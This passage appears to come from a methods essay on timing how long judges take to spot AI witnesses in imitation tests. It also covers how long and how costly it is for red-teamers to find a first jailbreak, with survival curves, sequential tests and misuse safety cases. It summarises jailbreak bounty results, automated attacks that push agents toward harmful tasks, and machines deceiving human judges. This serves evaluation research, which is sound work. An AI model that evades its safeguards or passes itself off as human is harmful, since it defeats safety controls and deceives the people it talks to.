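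Deriu and colleagues also tried to measure detection time directly. In an earlier version, readers opened the conversation one turn at a time and decided when to stop. They earned points for a correct answer and lost points for every extra turn, and the leader won a bonus. Some readers always decided after a single exchange, which amounted to guessing, and others always opened the whole conversation before deciding. Deriu and colleagues abandoned this version because it needed too much adjustment to be reliable. This is a warning for studies that ask judges to press a button when they are sure, because the recorded time depends partly on the scoring.

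The results are dated, since the bots were GPT-2 and its contemporaries, and the method assumed that judges would eventually recognise every bot. With a current system, five exchanges would leave almost every observation censored and the curves nearly flat. Researchers have since applied survival analysis to language models quite often, but mostly to events in a model's own behaviour. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), for example, plots the share of dialogues that have stayed safe after each of ten turns.

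### Why human witnesses need a curve too

Time to detection depends on both a judge's skill and their readiness to accuse, as raw accuracy does. A judge who calls every witness a machine after the first reply has the shortest possible time to detection but no skill. To separate skill from readiness to accuse, organisers need human witnesses and a second curve showing the share of humans whom judges have not yet accused.

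*Spot The Bot* included people for this reason, among others. Its judges labelled speakers correctly in 77 to 92 per cent of the conversations between two humans, depending on the set. When Deriu and colleagues tried the method on chats between people and bots from a public chatbot competition, the judges called the humans bots 45 per cent of the time. They attribute this to the poor quality of those chats. A bot's curve from that competition would have looked alarming without the people's curve for comparison.

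Suppose the judges in the ten-conversation example would also have accused 30 per cent of human witnesses by minute 15, roughly the rate at which warned judges make false accusations. General suspicion could then account for more than half of the 52-point drop in the machine's curve.

To compare two groups of judges fairly, both should falsely accuse humans at the same rate. Judges could rate their suspicion from 0 to 100 after every exchange, with human and machine witnesses alike. For each group, the organisers would then find the rating that only 5 per cent of human witnesses ever reach during a session, and define detection as the first time that a machine's rating reaches it. A cautious group and a group quick to accuse would get different cut-offs, so the difference in their detection times would reflect how well they tell machines from humans. The organisers should set the cut-off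 with one set of human witnesses and measure with another, because otherwise chance patterns in the first set will make the result look better than it is.

The 5 per cent limit on false accusations has to cover the whole session. A judge with a 2 per cent chance of wrongly accusing a human at each exchange will have accused 18 per cent of humans after ten exchanges and 45 per cent after thirty, so a longer test needs a stricter cut-off. It also takes many human witnesses to show that the false accusation rate is low. If judges accuse none of 20 humans, the true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

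The DeepSpeak result has no comparison with human partners. Barrington and colleagues' participants might have been just as quick to say that a stilted human stranger on a bad connection was an AI.

### How a judge's skill sets the time

Signal detection theory measures how accurate a judge is in a test of fixed length, while time to detection is how long the judge needs to reach a fixed level of accuracy. The mathematician Abraham Wald connected accuracy and test length in the 1940s with the sequential probability ratio test, a rule for deciding when to stop collecting evidence.

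After each exchange, an ideal judge works out how many times more likely the reply would be from a machine than from a human, takes the natural logarithm, and adds it to a running total. The judge says "machine" if the total reaches an upper limit and "human" if it reaches a lower one, and otherwise asks another question. The limits depend on the error rates the judge will accept. With 5 per cent errors in each direction, they are

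ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and −2.94.

If the witness is a machine, the total ends at the upper limit 95 per cent of the time and at the lower limit 5 per cent of the time, so its average final value is about 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94 = 2.65. The expected number of exchanges is 2.65 divided by the average evidence per exchange, measured in nats, the unit that natural logarithms produce. A judge who extracts 0.1 nats per exchange needs about 26 exchanges, and one who extracts 0.3 needs about 9. The calculation ignores the small amount by which the last exchange overshoots the limit. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses the same test to estimate how much text it would take to tell a cheaper language model from a leading one.

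If the evidence from each exchange follows a bell curve, its average in nats is half the square of the d′ per exchange. A judge who gets 0.1 nats per exchange has a d′ of 0.45, and one who gets 0.3 nats has a d′ of 0.77. Expected time is therefore inversely proportional to the square of d′, so doubling d′ cuts it to a quarter. Stopping as soon as the evidence allows also saves a good deal of time. The 0.1-nat judge would need about 54 exchanges to reach the same error rates in a test of fixed length.

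The formula can turn accuracy in a short test into a rough estimate of time to detection. Against ELIZA, the San Diego interrogators had a d′ of about 1.0 after about four exchanges with each witness, which is 0.5 per exchange, or 0.125 nats. At that rate they would have needed about 21 exchanges to reduce their error rate to 5 per cent, even against a program from the 1960s. The estimate assumes they would have kept learning at the same rate, which is doubtful for those who thought ELIZA was too rude to be an AI.

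A low base rate also lengthens the time to detection. A judge who starts at a probability of 1 per cent and wants to reach 95 per cent before accusing anyone needs ln(99 × 19), or about 7.5, nats of evidence. At 0.1 nats per exchange, that takes about 75 exchanges, roughly two and a half times as many as a judge who starts at even odds would need. So unaware judges who take a long time aren't necessarily bad at detection.

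No human judge keeps an exact running total, and two of the assumptions are probably wrong in ways that matter. Successive replies are not independent, as *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* acknowledges about text in general. A witness's fifth use of the same phrase adds less than the first, so real times should be longer than the formula's. The formula also assumes that judges read the evidence the right way round. Many San Diego interrogators took GPT-4.5's persona as a sign of a human. For a judge who makes that mistake consistently, the total drifts towards "human", and after about 26 exchanges at 0.1 nats the judge would be wrong 95 per cent of the time, and sure of it. Extra time would then only harden the error, and no survival curve would ever reach zero. (Accuracy rose a little in San Diego's fifteen-minute games, so some judges may correct their ideas as they go.)

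### Time and cost to a first jailbreak

Red-teaming has the same structure, with the first successful attack in place of detection. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) used programs to try to get AI agents to carry out harmful tasks. It measured time in attempts, with up to ten per task. Each attempt was a complete plan of attack with up to ten turns of conversation. The paper plots a discovery curve, which is 1 minus the survival curve and gives the share of tasks on which some attempt has succeeded so far. Tasks on which all ten attempts failed are right-censored at ten.

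Because every task had the same budget of ten attempts, the curve at each attempt is the share of tasks broken by then. Adding up its values over the ten attempts summarises the curve in one number. If two systems both fail on 60 per cent of tasks, but one always fails at the first attempt and the other always at the tenth, their totals are 6.0 and 0.6. The Kaplan–Meier method is needed when budgets differ, as they do among human testers who give up at different times.

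A Cox model then estimates how the language of the request affects the hazard, comparing each harmful task only with itself in other languages so that difficult tasks don't distort the result. For one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, the hazard in Telugu was between 0.44 and 0.74 times the hazard in English. The agent mostly seems to have complied in Telugu but used its tools badly and failed to complete the task, and Talokar and colleagues don't attribute the lower hazard to better refusals. A long time to first success can therefore be due to a system's incompetence as well as its defences.

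For human testers, organisers often report total hours, such as the estimated 4,720 in Anthropic's 2025 bounty programme, which recorded no universal jailbreak. If every hour carries the same chance of success, zero successes in 4,720 hours is good evidence that the average time to a universal jailbreak is at least a third of that, about 1,600 hours. But many people working for a few hours each is not equivalent to one person working for the same total, so it is safer to treat the 183 active testers as 183 observations, each censored when that person stopped. The survival curve then ends at the longest time anyone tried, so the programme can't show how attackers who persist for longer would do.

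Dollars are a natural clock for automated attacks, because a program can run thousands of attempts at once and finish in an hour. FAR.AI's technical paper, *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimates the expected cost to find a first universal jailbreak roughly as

price per attempt × candidates tried before a success × attempts per candidate.

Its imagined attacker tests each candidate method on eight requests, discards those that work on fewer than half, and checks the rest on about a hundred. The number of candidates tried depends on how common successes are and how much they differ from one another. Ten variations on one idea count as little more than one success, for the same reason that ten verdicts from one judge count for less than ten verdicts from ten judges.

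The estimated cost depends a lot on the formula. Dividing the total spent on Grok 4.5 by the number of universal jailbreaks found gives an average of about $58. The expected cost of a first success, calculated separately for each subject area, is between $102 and $206 in the four areas where the researchers found a universal jailbreak. An attacker who skipped the eight-request check would pay between $719 and $954. The ranking of the models stayed the same under the alternatives that FAR.AI tried. The costs assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's own software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would actually pay.

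Where the search found nothing, the paper reports a censored cost of more than $14,200. This is a 95 per cent lower bound on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists among the kinds of attack that the researchers sampled. A particular attacker might spend less. For example, if the average cost is $14,200 and the chance of success per dollar is constant, one attacker in ten succeeds for under $1,500.

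The event can be recorded wrongly here too, because a program graded the answers. When FAR.AI's staff checked a sample, they found that the program had missed 24 per cent of the real successes overall and 33 per cent of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a method that worked on every biology request would score about 67 per cent, below the 75 per cent needed for a universal jailbreak. The spread can't have been quite even, since the researchers recorded ten universal jailbreaks in biology for an earlier version of Grok. Still, biology is the only area where neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro has a finite cost, and missed successes may be part of the reason.

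## What would show that a time-to-detection measure is valid?

Researchers can calculate a time to detection from any set of conversations, even if the judges guessed at random. If the measure is valid, new judges from the same pool should produce a similar time, and judges should detect a weak program sooner than a strong one. The time should also agree with other measures of the same ability and predict something outside the test. No published measure appears to have met all these conditions.

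### New judges from the same pool

Two panels need many detections before their agreement means much. The natural logarithm of the ratio between their detection rates has a standard error of about

√(1/k₁ + 1/k₂),

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of detections. With 50 detections in each panel the standard error is 0.2, so two equally good panels judging the same machine could easily differ by a factor of 1.5. To keep chance differences below 25 per cent, each panel needs about 154 detections. If judges detect the machine in one conversation out of five, that takes 770 conversations.

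Red-team times seem to rest on far fewer observations. UK AISI, for instance, compared ten minutes for one system with seven hours for a later one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. If each time came from a single search, and the expert had the same chance of success in every minute, two equally strong systems would produce times at least 40-fold apart in 2/41, or 5 per cent, of comparisons, and at least tenfold apart in 2/11, or 18 per cent. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of the institute's red team (Davies, 2025), reports a tenfold gap between developers, from about 30 minutes to about five hours. The institute may have run several searches per system. In any case, the 40-fold ratio is weaker evidence of improvement than the difference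 in methods, since the first system was broken through a published weakness and the second required a new method.

### Weak and strong systems

A designer can't assume that a more capable AI will imitate a person better. In the five-minute San Diego tests, GPT-4o with the short prompt won no more games than ELIZA, which is about sixty years older. When Di Maio and colleagues compared several language models in group discussions, human accuracy ranged from 64 to 74 per cent and was highest against the largest model.

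Deliberately weakening one system is safer. For example, the designer could program a machine to contradict itself about its home town at the sixth exchange. If the measure works, detections should rise soon after that exchange and not before it. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026) used a related check. Participants judged 20 medical dialogues, half of them with a program playing the patient, and some received a hint drawn from 1,045 annotated turns. If the hint improved their accuracy, that would be evidence that the task can pick up subtle differences.

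### The fifteen-minute replication

Jones and Bergen ran the best-known test of whether their results would hold in longer games. They preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 205 new Prolific participants, who completed 396 games. Each person played two games as interrogator and two as witness. Every game lasted fifteen minutes because players could not end one early, and the median conversation had 22 messages, compared with eight in the shorter games.

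| AI witness | Win rate, five minutes (Prolific) | Win rate, fifteen minutes (Prolific) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 76% (111 of 147) | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona prompt | not tested | 59% (89 of 150) |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona prompt | 65% (90 of 139) | 56% (84 of 151) |
| ELIZA | 27% (20 of 73) | 17% (16 of 95) |

Interrogators identified ELIZA 83 per cent of the time but did no better than chance against the two language models. GPT-5's win rate was marginally above 50 per cent, and LLaMa's did not differ significantly from 50 per cent.

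LLaMa and ELIZA each scored about ten points lower than in the five-minute games. Either drop alone could be chance (p is about 0.1 for each), but the two together are less likely to be (p is about 0.02, without adjusting for repeated games by the same people). Even if the drop is real, time may not be the cause. The participants were different people, tested later, when people's ideas about AI may have changed. They couldn't stop early, and they played half as many games as interrogator. Temtsin and colleagues point out that for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, the model changed as well.

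The replication allows a rough test of the theory that evidence accumulates steadily. If it does, d′ grows with the square root of the number of messages, so going from 8 to 22 messages multiplies it by 1.66. Applied to ELIZA's five-minute results, this formula predicts 84 per cent accuracy at fifteen minutes, and the observed figure was 83. For LLaMa, the interrogators' d′ at five minutes was negative, so the formula predicts that their accuracy would fall from 35 to 27 per cent, but it rose to 44. The short test therefore predicted the longer one only for the machine that interrogators usually identified correctly, perhaps because extra time with LLaMa let some of them revise their ideas.

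### Do longer conversations help?

In the five-minute games, interrogators were less accurate in longer games against ELIZA and more accurate in longer games against LLaMa. Anyone who recognised ELIZA at once could stop early, so the people who played longer games against it were probably unsure. That would explain why the ELIZA result seems to contradict the replication. When nobody could stop early, the number of messages had no relationship with accuracy. If judges choose the length of a game, the relationship between length and accuracy doesn't show how more time would affect their accuracy.

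In the Collective Turing Test, Bouleimen and colleagues set the length of the discussions themselves, showing participants the first 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 16 comments of a real Reddit discussion beside an AI version of the same length. They had predicted that longer discussions would be easier to tell apart, but found no significant trend across 1,205 judgements (p = 0.36). Accuracy peaked at eight comments and was close to chance at sixteen. Only the difference between one comment and eight was significant. Because they compared five lengths with the shortest, there was roughly a one in five chance that at least one difference would be significant by chance even if length had no effect, so the peak may not be real.

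The lack of a trend is also weak evidence that length makes no difference. Bouleimen and colleagues' estimate corresponds to a rise of about four percentage points between 1 and 16 comments for GPT-4o, but the range implied by the p-value runs from a fall of five points to a rise of eleven. Their participants were also displaced judges, who couldn't use a longer thread to ask more questions. Listeners to recorded speech in *Human or Machine?* showed no significant trend with length either.

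### Agreement with other measures

Some automated judges have blind spots that people don't, which can make them misleading as a check on human detection times. Hager and colleagues found that GPTZero, the best program overall on the San Diego transcripts, was right only 59 per cent of the time when the machine was ELIZA. GPTZero detects statistical patterns typical of popular language models, which ELIZA doesn't produce. A researcher who checked human detection times against GPTZero would conclude that ELIZA imitated people well and that the human judges were mistaken.

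Automated measures can also differ in how they change with dialogue length. *DialogueForge* (2025) used language models to judge simulated conversations between users and chatbots. As the dialogues grew from 6 to 12 turns, the share that passed as human fell for every system on one measure, while a measure based on comparison with real dialogues changed much less. It therefore makes sense to decide in advance which measures should agree with human judges' detection times, and for which machines.

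A time measure should also not correlate too closely with measures of other things. Davies reports that models' scores on capability benchmarks explain only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well they resist jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). If the benchmarks had explained nearly all of it, timing the attacks would have added little.

### What judges do with the time

A judge may decide after three exchanges and spend the rest of the test looking for confirmation. The extra minutes then add to the recorded time without affecting the verdict. Accuracy would stop improving in longer tests, but the same would happen if the machine's later answers contained no new clues. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could show the first half of each transcript to one group of new readers and the second half to another. If both groups identify the machine equally well, the second half contained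 clues that the judges ignored. Asking judges for a rating after every exchange would also help, but only a random half should do it, because rating may commit them to an early opinion.

Fatigue can hide the benefit of extra time. Participants in the fifteen-minute replication typed for an hour in total, compared with at most forty minutes in the original. Bouleimen and colleagues also suggest tiredness as one reason for the poor results on sixteen comments. Practice can have the opposite effect, so a study that always puts the longest test last cannot separate the effect of time from that of experience. Each judge should work under the different time limits in random order, after a warm-up like the one Temtsin and colleagues gave their interrogators.

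A deadline creates false detections if judges must give a verdict when it arrives. Suppose the deadline is 15 minutes, and by then 40 of 100 judges have identified the machine and the other 60 have no idea. About 30 of the 60 will guess right, so the researchers will record 70 detections, 30 of them at minute 15. An "undecided" option avoids this, because the researchers can treat the undecided tests as censored at minute 15. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) suggests thirty-minute conversations or an open test in which players continue until they are certain. Temtsin and colleagues set no limit, and only four of their games ended within five minutes. A five-minute limit would have forced a verdict in at least 33 of their 37 games against the machine.

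Judges can also be fast because they are careless. By the calculation that gives Wald's ideal judge about 26 exchanges at 0.1 nats each for a 5 per cent error rate, a judge who accepts 20 per cent errors needs only

(0.8 − 0.2) × ln 4 / 0.1 ≈ 8 exchanges.

That judge is three times as fast with the same skill. A flat fee per game rewards this behaviour, which is another reason to compare panels only at equal rates of false accusation.

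### From minutes to hours

If most tests end without a detection, the estimated median detection time depends mainly on the curve the researcher chooses to fit. Suppose 20 of 100 judges identify a machine within fifteen minutes, seven or eight of them in the first five. These data fit both a constant hazard and a log-normal curve, whose hazard eventually falls. In the log-normal curve, the logarithm of the detection time follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 2.

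| Assumed curve | Detected by 5 minutes | Detected by 15 minutes | Median time | Still undetected after 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 7% | 20% | 47 minutes | 1% |
| Log-normal | 8% | 20% | 81 minutes | 26% |

A hundred judges are too few to distinguish 7 per cent from 8, but the two curves differ enormously at the fifth hour. A third possibility is that some judges would never identify the machine, in which case there may be no median. The log-normal is a reasonable candidate, since Temtsin and colleagues found that their games against the machine followed a log-normal distribution, though with a much narrower spread. Only longer tests can show which possibility is right. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or several hours, partly because these would better estimate how well a machine could deceive someone over a long period.

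### The clock in red-teaming

Red-teamers work at home and at odd times, so organisers often have to estimate their hours. For the Anthropic bounty programme with 183 active testers, Sharma and colleagues divided time into intervals of equal length, counted the intervals in which each tester sent at least one message to the system, and multiplied that count by the interval length. Midway through the programme, they asked testers how many hours they had worked, and chose the interval length that brought the estimate closest to the total reported by the 69 who answered.

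This method can misestimate how long an individual worked. If the intervals were half an hour long, someone who sent one message at 10.29 and another at 10.31 would be credited with an hour, while someone who worked continuously from 10.00 to 10.30 would be credited with half an hour. Such errors partly cancel out over many people, but an error in the self-reports doesn't. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may overstate their hours, which would make the intervals too long for everyone. They told testers that the $50 survey payment didn't depend on their answer. Excluding traffic too fast for a human changed the estimate by less than 150 hours, so automated messages had little effect.

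To find the margin of error, Sharma and colleagues repeatedly fitted the interval length to 45 of the 69 respondents and predicted the total hours of the other 24. The ordinary calculation gave far too narrow a range, and they had to use a nominal 99.9 per cent range to contain the true total 90 per cent of the time. This range ran from 3,242 to 7,417 hours around the estimate of 4,720. The lower limit of about 1,600 hours on the average time to a universal jailbreak therefore becomes about 1,080 at one end of the range and 2,470 at the other. The range doesn't account for a shared tendency to exaggerate, because they treated the self-reports as the truth.

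### What a safety case does with the number

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below some limit. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. Each red-teamer produces a curve relating the time spent evading safeguards to the number of harmful requests answered. The developer adds time for account bans, which a separate team tests, and extends the combined curves into a smooth trend. The central equation is

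P_safe(r/Q + E(r)) = P_open(r/Q).

P_open and P_safe are an attacker's chances of success with the unprotected and the protected model, given the time spent. The attacker makes Q requests per day with the unprotected model, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. The safeguards therefore only delay the attacker, which reduces risk because some attackers give up before finishing. The developer multiplies the resulting probability of success by the expected number of attempts and the damage from each success.

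Suppose an attack takes 100 hours with the unprotected model, and attackers persist for 100 hours on average, with a constant chance of giving up. Then 37 per cent last long enough to finish (e⁻¹). If red-teamers need another 200 hours to evade the safeguards, the predicted share falls to 5 per cent (e⁻³). But if real attackers evade the safeguards twice as fast as the testers, in 100 hours, 13.5 per cent finish and the true risk is 2.7 times the estimate. If they take twice as long as the testers, the estimate is about seven times too high. Misreported hours also distort the estimate. If testers overstated their time by a quarter, the real evasion time is 160 hours and the risk is 1.5 times the estimate.

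For this reason, Clymer and colleagues require red-teamers to be more competent on average than novice attackers, with at least the same resources and strong incentives. The developer hires contractors with proven skill at evading safeguards, pays large bonuses and bars them from holding shares in the company. Dropping contractors who do much worse than their peers shortens the measured time, which makes the estimate more cautious. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, E(r) falls to almost nothing for everyone, however competent the red-teamers were. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue after release, and the developer to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. In their simulation, which they call a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, risk takes three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak appears.

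The evasion time also has to be measured on the kinds of request the evaluation is meant to cover, because a time measured on biological misuse predicts little about other harmful content. Davies reports evasion times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, and says that a model can look robust in its developer's published safety report and then produce toxic text for people on Twitter soon after release.

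### A minimal validation plan

For an imitation test, organisers could recruit two panels of 600 judges from the same pool, some weeks apart. Each judge would hold three conversations, with time limits of 5, 15 and 45 minutes in random order. Half the witnesses would be human. The others would be ELIZA, a current language model with a persona prompt, and the same model with a planted contradiction. Each panel would produce 100 conversations for every combination of machine and time limit, enough to estimate a detection rate to within about ten percentage points. Judges could answer "undecided" at the deadline, and the organisers would set the cut-off for detection using the first panel's results for human witnesses.

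The two panels would need at most 1,950 paid hours, two thirds for judges and one third for human witnesses. At the £9 an hour that Bouleimen and colleagues paid, this would cost about £17,600, much less than the $95,000 Anthropic paid in its bounty programme.

Before the second panel starts, the organisers should register predictions that could fail, including the order of the machines, the largest difference between panels that counts as agreement, and the share of detections at 45 minutes, calculated from the shorter tests alone. Numerical predictions are safer than verbal ones, which a typing error can reverse. Bouleimen and colleagues registered a prediction that the success rate would be higher against Llama than against GPT-4o when they meant lower, and the mistake was clear only from the accompanying explanation.

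For red-teaming, the same plan would need two separately recruited groups of testers and a second copy of the safeguard with a planted weakness. The testers should log their hours as they work, so nobody has to reconstruct them from messages. The registered prediction would be how long outsiders will take to find a universal jailbreak after release, which the developer can check against reports from its bounty programme and the public.
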